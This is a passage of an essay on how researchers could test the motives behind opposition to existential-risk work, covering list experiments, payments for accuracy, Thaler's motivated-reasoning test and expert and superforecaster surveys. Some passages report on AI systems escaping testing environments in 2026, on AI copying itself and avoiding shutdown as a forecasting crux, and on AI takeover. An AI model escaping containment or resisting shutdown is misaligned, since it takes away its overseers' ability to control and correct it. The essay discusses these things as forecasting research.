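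| Researchers score forecasts | Accuracy depends on how good the reasons are | Public forecasts do worse than private ones | Errors lean towards what the person wants | Forecasts are better than the person's arguments |

The signalling column assumes people are saying something they don't quite believe. If Ruth has agreed with the doctors for so long that she now shares their view, she will give the same answer in private as in public, and the results will look like motivated reasoning.

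Stated reasons and implicit knowledge predict nearly the same results in the first three rows, so no amount of privacy or payment will tell them apart. Scoring Ruth's predictions would be more useful. Someone could give her forty old proposals from other charities, with the names removed and half of them successful, and ask her which ones failed. If she guessed, she would get about 20 right and have less than a 1% chance of getting 28 or more. If she got 30 right and couldn't explain how, the board would have good evidence that she knows something about proposals that she can't put into words.

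### Taking away the audience

The board could hold a secret ballot to find out whether its members vote differently when the others can see. If a show of hands went six to three against the grant and a secret ballot went five to four in favour, at least two trustees must have switched because their votes were hidden, unless they had changed their minds in between.

Surveys can offer more privacy than a ballot among nine people. In a list experiment, researchers give one randomly chosen group four ordinary statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Preventing human extinction should not be a government priority now." If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.35, about 25% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though almost none of them has revealed it.

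This works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four, and if people report the true total. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which tries the method on language models instead of people, states both assumptions. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains that if the list is too short, some people will agree with every statement, which reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the list is too long, people lose count and the totals become less reliable.

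Hiding the answers also makes the estimate much less precise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2. According to a summary of *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), thirty years of list experiments suggest that the bias from asking directly is often under 10 points and sometimes negligible. Even a list experiment this large could therefore easily miss a bias of the usual size.

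No list experiment on attitudes to existential risk seems to have been published. Anyone planning one should decide beforehand which answer people are likely to find embarrassing. Since most Americans say they are worried about AI and human survival, people may be embarrassed to say they don't care. In that case, measured opposition would be higher in a list experiment, where individual answers are private, than in response to a direct question.

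An anonymous online survey is already fairly private, so comparing it with a list experiment would understate how much people adjust what they say at work. Researchers would learn more by surveying a department like that of Tom, the civil servant who kept quiet about pathogens, with a random half of the staff answering anonymously and the other half in front of their colleagues.

### Paying for accuracy

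Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the American budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested whether people believe such things or just enjoy praising one party and criticising the other. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", greatly reduced the gap between the parties, which means that much of the apparent disagreement came from people showing support for their party and not from what they believed.

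Consider a Republican who thinks there is a 70% chance that the deficit fell under Clinton, but gets 20 cents' worth of pleasure from saying that it rose. With a payment of *m* cents for a correct answer, she will say that it fell if

0.7m > 20 + 0.3m,

which means a payment of more than 50 cents. If she were only 55% sure, it would take more than two dollars. People who are nearly undecided give up little by cheering, which is one reason to pay for "don't know" as well.

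Payment is much better at uncovering insincere answers than at correcting biased beliefs. If Ruth has already convinced herself that the pandemic risk is tiny, she will happily bet on it. Offering payment before she reads the report might do more, because it gives her a reason to read carefully. But if payment changes someone's answer, the new answer may still not be what they believe, because they may be guessing what the researchers consider correct.

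Paying people for accurate predictions can make their answers about extinction less honest, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting that everyone would die. Someone who only wants to win money should therefore say that the probability is zero, whatever they think. Anyone analysing the answers would then see a reassuringly low estimate caused by the payment.

One way round this is to pay the worried person first. A sceptic gives him $100 today, and he pays back $150 in ten years if humanity survives. Suppose that, leaving aside any fear of extinction, he would need a return of 3% a year to put off spending money. He should then accept if he thinks the chance of extinction in that time is above roughly 10%. If he would need 4%, the threshold is only about 1%. His decision therefore depends at least as much on his patience as on his estimate of the risk. The sceptic must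 also trust him to repay.

### Questions with an earlier answer

Researchers can instead pay for forecasts that they will be able to check, such as whether a laboratory accident will cause an outbreak in the next two years. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, an economics experiment on motivated reasoning, used a scoring rule that would suit such questions. Someone who gives a probability of *a* earns

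- 100 × (1 − (1 − a)²) points if the answer turns out to be yes
- 100 × (1 − a²) points if it turns out to be no.

Saying what you believe gives you the highest expected score. A person who thinks the chance is 30% can expect 79 points for saying 30% and 70 points for saying zero. Reporting a belief of *p* as *a* lowers the expected score by 100(*a* − *p*)² points, so a small misreport makes very little difference. Someone who cares about looking sensible may gladly give up a quarter of a point to say 25%.

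It takes many questions to detect whether someone's forecasts are consistently too low or too high. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and ten of them happen, the forecasts were probably too low. If the forecaster had judged only five events and one happened, that would show very little.

The main weakness is that someone can be right about laboratory accidents and still be wrong about extinction. A near-term question is useful only if its answer should change estimates of the larger risk, and both sides need to agree on that beforehand. Sceptical and worried forecasters have therefore sometimes worked together to find such questions.

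Researchers can also ask Tom's colleagues whether they support more work on pathogens, then pay each of them for guessing how many of the others said yes. If 80% support it and the average guess is 40%, the department is a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. The method is a less direct way to find out what Tom himself believes, because he may assume that others think as he does, or he may know that they don't.

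### Thaler's test

The arithmetic of Anna and Ben suggests that nobody could detect a motive from how people respond to evidence. Thaler got round this problem by giving people a message that should teach them nothing about whether to trust its source.

Participants in the experiment first answered a factual question with a median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. For one question, they learned that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, just before Barack Obama became president, and guessed the rate in 2016.

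Each participant then saw a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random: True News, whose messages were always true, or Fake News, whose messages were always false. Participants didn't know which source they had, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

A neutral reasoner should give the same answer for either message. Let *t* be the probability, before the message arrives, that the source is True News. Since the participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below the guess, True News would say "greater" half the time and so would Fake News. Bayes' rule then gives

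P(True News, given "greater") = (t × ½) ÷ (t × ½ + (1 − t) × ½) = t.

The calculation for "less" is identical. It doesn't matter whether the participant first thought the murder rate was 30 or 90, because the message is always about that person's own guess. This removes the effect of differing starting beliefs, which makes most other experiments hard to interpret. Someone who trusts one message more than the other is responding to something besides the evidence, plausibly a wish for the message to be true.

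Thaler ran the test on 987 Americans who passed the attention checks, using nine politically charged topics, including climate change, gun laws and immigration. On average, participants thought messages favourable to their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than unfavourable ones. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The main results held in a new sample a year later.

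The participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by about 6 points. This follows from the design, because if wishful thinking has already pushed a guess too high, the false message says "greater", which is also what the person would like to hear.

A few participants may instead have used the question about the source to show support for their party. Thaler checked this by asking half of all participants for a second guess. They moved their guesses towards favourable messages more often than towards unfavourable ones, which suggests that they trusted the favourable ones more. It is harder to rule out that the second screen made people think for longer, which brought them closer to their party's view. Thaler found no sign that they spent more time on favourable messages.

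The test also misses any motive that doesn't affect how people respond to each new message. If Ruth's motive lowered her first guess and then had no further effect, she would trust both messages equally and look neutral. A gap is still good evidence of motivated reasoning, but someone who shows no gap may also have biased beliefs.

### A version for extinction risk

Researchers need a question with a known answer for this test, so they can't ask for the probability of extinction. They could ask about a fact that makes extinction seem more or less likely. For pandemics, that could be how many laboratory-acquired infections scientists reported worldwide between 2000 and 2021. A low number would suit Ruth, because it would make the grant look less urgent, and a high number would suit Paul.

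If Ruth guesses 200, she will see a message saying that the answer is either greater or less than 200. Suppose trustees with competing programmes give "greater" a 45% chance of being true and "less" a 57% chance. That 12-point gap would suggest they would rather the number were low. The researchers could ask people like Paul the same question and see whether their gap runs the other way, and how large it is.

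They would also need some neutral questions, in case people just trust the word "less" more. They should avoid questions that most people would answer with the same round number, because someone who guesses exactly right can't receive either message.

The result would apply to groups, and we could learn little from it about Ruth. In Thaler's data, answers about the same kind of message varied by about 25 points. If Ruth answered ten questions, five on each kind of message, her own gap would have a typical error of about 16 points, which is larger than the effect Thaler found.

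Thaler's topics didn't include extinction. The closest was whether scientists agree about climate change. There seems to be no published version of the test that includes extinction, but one would be cheap to run, since the original ran online and paid each person a few dollars plus a possible $10 bonus.

### Arguing, remedies and messengers

Most information in real life comes from sources that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used this more realistic kind of information and relied on a different principle, that the order in which people learn things shouldn't affect their final beliefs.

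In the first experiment, participants read reasons for or against a proposal that Americans had voted on, and learned which party's politicians supported it. Some learned about the politicians first, and others last. If learning about the politicians first biased how people read the reasons, support from their own party should have had more influence when it came first. It had no more influence in that order, although it affected people's votes more than twice as strongly as a reason in favour did.

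In the second experiment, a random draw decided whether participants had to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people who argued for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. The effect still appeared, but was smaller, when researchers paid people for predicting how others would vote.

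Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think, and arises mainly when someone is trying to win an argument. That is hard to reconcile with Thaler's results, in which party loyalty had an effect even though no one was arguing. Perhaps wishes influence people's judgment more when they read a bare message saying "greater" or "less" than when they read a paragraph of reasons. But the second experiment is uncomfortable for people who argue about existential risk in public, on either side. Someone who agrees to write an article against the cause and then starts reading about it is in the same position as the participants who showed the larger effect, as is someone who takes a job as an advocate and then catches up on the evidence.

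Researchers can also look for a motive by varying the remedy presented with a forecast, but people may infer from the remedy who wrote the forecast, as Campbell and Kay's readers might have done. In an experiment on AI, researchers could prevent this by telling people that a coin toss decided whether the forecast came with a halt to development or a set of safety standards. If people who saw the halt still gave a lower probability of catastrophe than those who saw the standards, dislike of the halt would be a much more convincing explanation.

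The same method would help test whether the messenger matters. One reader who commented on the Rethink Priorities survey suspected that people often decide what to think about AI by asking whether people like them are worried. Researchers could easily have a nurse and a programmer deliver the same warning, but listeners might have good reasons to believe the programmer more. Those reasons would mostly disappear if listeners knew that a coin toss had picked the speaker and that somebody else had written the text.

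### Information and expertise

People can criticize new evidence even when it changes their beliefs. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) describe a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which women read about research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Those who drank a lot of coffee judged the research more harshly than other people did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. Ruth might likewise criticize the institute's report harshly at the meeting and still go home more worried about pandemics. Researchers should therefore ask for her probability estimate before and after she reads the report, as well as her opinion of it.

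Asking opponents of work on existential risk to think harder probably wouldn't reveal much about why they object. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself did not. If people object because their side does, describing an actual proposal might change their answers. Such a change wouldn't prove that they had been signalling, since following your party is a reasonable shortcut when you know nothing else about a policy.

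The evidence about expertise is mixed. Kahan's results on gun control suggest that better reasoners are more biased by their politics. To test this, Tappin and colleagues asked people how likely various political statements were to be true, and then showed them the word TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew was correct two times out of three. The researchers could therefore calculate what each person should have believed afterwards. For example, someone who started at 20% and saw TRUE should have moved to 33%. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct figure, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased.

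*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) may help to explain the conflict. Higher cognitive ability generally made people better at judging news, but on some topics it increased motivated judgements, and more complex topics produced more of them. Existential risk is a very complex topic, so experts may make motivated judgements about it too. But if experts disagree more than the public does, that alone doesn't show bias, because they may have read different things.

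### An invented survey

Suppose a researcher asks a large group of charity trustees whether they oppose prioritising existential risk. A random half answer in front of their colleagues, and the rest answer anonymously. In front of colleagues, 40% say they oppose it, compared with 25% anonymously. These figures and the probabilities that follow are invented.

Before the survey, the researcher thought there was a 20% chance that playing to the audience was a large part of this group's opposition. If it was, the probability of a fall of about 15 points was 50%. If it wasn't, the probability was only 5%, because the fall would need another cause, such as a difference in how the two halves understood the question. The result was therefore ten times as likely if playing to the audience was a large part of the opposition, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4 and the probability from 20% to about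 71%.

The fall doesn't support the other explanations, because trustees who mean what they say, want to protect a budget, or have a well-founded hunch would all give the same answer in private as in public. If the researcher thought there was a 30% chance that motivated reasoning was a large part of the opposition, that estimate should stay at 30%, because the fall was equally likely with or without it. Evidence of signalling is no reason to lower the estimate, since both can be true of the same group.

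For every 40 people who opposed the cause in public, there were apparently about 15 fewer opponents in private. This is a net change, so if 5 other people supported the cause in public but opposed it in private, about 20 public opponents must have dropped their opposition.

The survey provides very little evidence about why the remaining 25% are opposed. Some may have excellent reasons. Others may have absorbed their colleagues' view so thoroughly that they give the same answer in private, so signalling may be part of the explanation even for them. The fall also doesn't show that what the 15 said publicly was false, because a person can repeat a true statement to impress a colleague.

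### More than one cause at a time

Testing one motive at a time and adding up the results can give a badly wrong explanation of the remaining 25% when people have more than one motive. Suppose ten trustees all have sceptical colleagues and programmes that would lose money, and either motive is enough to make them oppose the grant. A secret ballot alone would change no votes, and neither would a promise to protect their budgets. The researcher would conclude from each test that the motive was irrelevant, although doing both together would win over all ten trustees.

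The opposite can happen too. If each of the ten trustees opposes the grant only because both motives are present, either a secret ballot or the promise alone will win over all ten. Adding the two results would then account for twenty opponents when there were only ten. To avoid both mistakes, researchers need four randomly chosen groups: one with a secret ballot, one with the promise, one with both and one with neither.

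The useful question is therefore how much opposition would remain if a particular motive were absent, and among whom, rather than which of the four explanations is true. The answers will probably vary a lot. An engineer at an AI company may have colleagues to please and shares to protect, while a retired teacher answering an anonymous poll has neither and may just think that the cost of living matters more. If privacy reduced opposition from 40% to 25% among trustees but left it at 40% among engineers, a secret ballot would not help a supporter persuade the engineers. The supporter would do better to find out next whether the engineers' estimates of the risk depend on which remedy is proposed.

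## What have studies of experts and forecasters found?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The other 89 were experts on existential risk in general or on particular dangers such as AI or nuclear war. The typical expert said 6% and the typical superforecaster said 1%.

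Many people oppose prioritising existential risk because they think it improbable, and the superforecasters still held a version of that view after months of argument. The institute didn't ask anyone to vote against a grant, so a superforecaster who says 1% isn't an opponent in the way Ruth is. The superforecasters also predicted many smaller things, so we can check some of their judgement.

### The tournament of 2022

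In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Prizes for accuracy don't work for forecasts of extinction, so on questions about the distant future the organisers rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

The main results are in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues).

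| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

*A catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The experts in the last two rows are AI experts.*

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had strong reasons to share their best arguments.

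The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered pathogens, although the gap was widest for AI. A motive that concerns only AI, such as owning shares in an AI company, therefore can't fully explain their low estimates. Someone who thinks humanity is generally hard to wipe out would give low estimates for all these dangers.

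The way participants were recruited probably explains part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people who attend such meetings are more likely than most to have already worried about extinction. One participant also complained of seeing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The 3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general believed.

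Some participants also thought the discussion was poor. One recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. A few absurd answers like that hardly affect a median, but they make it less surprising that nobody changed their mind.

The smallest estimates may also be unreliable. When the organisers asked members of the public a question about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less easily swayed by wording, but Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

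The superforecasters thought AI extinction very unlikely, but they evidently still wanted more work on it. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They had to spend the money on existential risk, so we don't know whether they would have taken it from work on malaria.

### Whose forecasts came true?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it much more.

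| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
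| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four tests all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who failed to foresee it would get all four wrong for one reason. If we count them as a single test and use the average probability in each column, the results are only 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the tests were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the ratio would be about 65.

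The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts generally expect technology to advance quickly, which would explain why they did better on AI than on hydrogen.

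Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change is therefore sensible for most subjects, but it made their forecasts about AI inaccurate.

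The institute also found that the most accurate individuals were about as worried about the long-term risks as the others were. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero.

This result means that forecasters' track records don't show which side has implicit knowledge. If the sceptics had a well-founded sense of what the future holds, we might expect the least worried people to have made the best forecasts. The result also doesn't support the view, held by some supporters, that worry comes from seeing further ahead. But 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities, measure a person's skill rather poorly, which makes any real correlation look smaller. Many more of the questions will have answers in 2030.

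The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but their forecasts about extinction have not so far been proved wrong. Someone who had expected the gold medal much sooner could still have thought that killing everyone is very hard. The institute brought the two sides together again to test how much of their disagreement depends on such near-term questions.

### Two months of argument

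In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained themselves well. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also chose 11 people whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute picked people who disagreed, the size of the initial gap isn't evidence about experts in general, and the useful result is whether the gap closed.

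The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would not count, although most supporters of the cause would call that an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than extinction.

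The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view.

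By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

Even the small fall in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

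Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that two had turned out to be wrong: that the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other's arguments, and that they expected different things to happen by 2030. He said there was significant evidence for the other two: that the sides agree about the next few years but differ about the longer term, and that their real disagreement is about how the world works, with AI as just one example.

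The evidence against the first explanation is fairly good. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics. Listing an argument is a modest test of understanding, but it is hard to argue that these sceptics had never heard the case for worrying.

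It also seems unlikely that the skeptics couldn't bear to think about the subject, since they spent more than twice as long on it as the people who were worried. The institute paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, but someone who found extinction unbearable to think about would presumably have earned money another way. This is weaker evidence about people who would never have volunteered.

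The failure to converge is less striking when compared with other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in one, mostly on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. People who have publicly defended a view for years seldom abandon it, so the two groups' failure to converge is not evidence of a motive peculiar to existential risk.

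Karger is right that there is no evidence the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours, but there is also no evidence that they would still have disagreed.

### What would change their minds?

The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider an AI catastrophe if that event happened.

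One of the best questions asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding, and the sceptics would become more worried if there was one.

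The sceptics couldn't have expected to move much, whatever the question. Someone's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later:

estimate now = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't happen × estimate if it doesn't).

Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% works out to 0.1%. If they thought they were more likely than that to reach 1%, they should raise their estimate now. So expecting only a small change isn't evidence of a closed mind.

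Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, but that if it occurred, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. A tenfold rise is a large response to one piece of evidence. It fits the sceptics' stated reason for doubt, that the case for worrying rested on theory and had too few real demonstrations. Their new estimate would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

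Sceptics might not need to raise their estimates of the risk to support action. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance. Someone who wants a government programme may be able to get these sceptics' votes without first convincing them that an estimate of 20% is right.

The two sides needed different evidence. Besides demonstrations of AI seeking power, the sceptics cared most about the development of lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, and about whether two major powers would go to war, which might set off a race to build more capable AI. Neither side expected to learn much about catastrophe from AI's near-term effect on the economy or its progress on many ordinary abilities. That helps explain why the superforecasters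 could be so wrong about mathematics tests without having to change their view of extinction.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be signalling, if people want to hold opinions their colleagues respect. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that only surprising new information could have changed their peers' minds. The forecasts don't show which explanation is right, but researchers could test this by telling sceptics that respected colleagues had become worried after reading a certain report, then letting the sceptics read it themselves. Sceptics who were relying on colleagues for information should care much less about their opinion once the report was available.

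### Did the events of 2026 move anyone?

In the summer of 2026, models broke out of their testing environments, which is close to the evidence the sceptics had asked for. The break-outs don't settle the METR question, because they don't prove that a model can also copy itself, support itself and resist being shut down. But they are real events that resemble what had previously been theory, so sceptics who meant what they said in 2023 ought to be somewhat more worried now.

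The best place to look for such a change is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) still used that survey for the experts' view of the chance of an AI catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The survey ended just too early to show whether anyone changed their mind over the summer, but its figures can serve as a baseline for later surveys.

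They do show how much experts' estimates of the risk depend on the speed of AI progress. If AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If it could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by then, the figure was 10%. The tournament's AI experts had given 12% in 2022, for the same kind of catastrophe and without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts appear less worried than the tournament's, even though AI has advanced a great deal since then. The difference probably has more to do with whom the institute recruited than with experts becoming less worried.

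The panel also asked about smaller disasters, ones that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of AI causing one by 2050, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Someone who denied that AI was dangerous because they disliked the thought would hardly have given 70%. The superforecasters seem quite willing to predict serious harm from AI, but they have doubted that it would end humanity this century.

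An earlier survey, in April and May 2026, shows more directly that superforecasters respond to events. It repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology like the credit card and 8 is one like electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half.

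On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. They expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, while the experts expect it in 2030. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

If the two groups had disagreed about catastrophe mainly because the superforecasters thought AI was overhyped, the disagreement should now be shrinking. We can't yet tell from the panel whether it is, because the panel includes no earlier figures for catastrophe. The institute could also go back to the 11 sceptics of 2023, who recorded in advance how much particular evidence would change their views, and check whether their views changed as much as they predicted.

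### The same danger, centuries later

The two groups from 2023 disagreed much less about the distant future. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of three outcomes in the next 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median concerned participant said 40% and the median sceptic said 30%.

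Part of this agreement comes from counting less extreme outcomes. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group's median was 32%. The groups were still far apart, so the longer period must explain much of the agreement.

If a sceptic spreads the 30% evenly over the whole period, about 2.3 percentage points fall before 2100. The concerned group thought most of the danger would come before then.

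The two sides broadly agreed about when AI would become powerful. The sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group said 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

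Some sceptics thought that a powerful AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, and that for a long time there would be a few tasks only humans could do. They expected society to respond better to the danger, and thought that killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI.

These are ordinary reasons, and they closely resemble the answer "not yet", which about a fifth of the dissenters gave Rethink Priorities in 2023, but the sceptics had thought about how long there was to wait. Someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably put off most of the work, for the reasons Toby Ord gives. But nobody can be very sure of a date four centuries away, and a sceptic who sees even a small chance of the danger coming in 2045 still has reason to do some of the work now. Many participants on both sides stressed how little they trusted their own long-range forecasts.

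The two groups' dates rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

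This last difference could reflect principle or convenience. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that we would need to know whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Researchers could check this by giving both groups long arguments about unfamiliar subjects, such as the future of fisheries or of a foreign pension system, and asking how much each argument changed their views.

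Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break has to explain, step by step, how it would happen. That seems right, but as a third reader replied, it doesn't make the long arguments any more reliable.

Each side can also accuse the other of relying on a long chain of events. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The sceptics' summary of their case doesn't mention the concerned group's point. Suppose there are five steps, each with a probability of 0.8. If extinction requires all five, its probability is 33%. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is 67%. The choice of which outcome requires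 the chain can therefore matter as much as the probabilities assigned to the steps, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle that choice.

Assumptions like these are hard to put into words, so one side's could be implicit knowledge. But the tournament scores don't favour either side.

The disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group may partly reflect temperament. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered emails more readily, which led Forecasting Research Institute staff to wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait. If these guesses are right, temperament would explain why particular people ended up on each side without any of them trying to impress anyone or protect an interest, but not which temperament leads to more accurate forecasts.

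### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Unlike the sceptics in the collaboration, many sceptics may not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics and about a tenth AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew various terms and whether they agreed with statements about AI.

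Most respondents knew little about the theory behind the warnings. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

The people who knew least were also the least worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

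That may be true, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation must also come from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and were much less likely than the others to think the risks overstated.

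The causation could easily run the other way, since researchers who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary than those who think the worry is silly.

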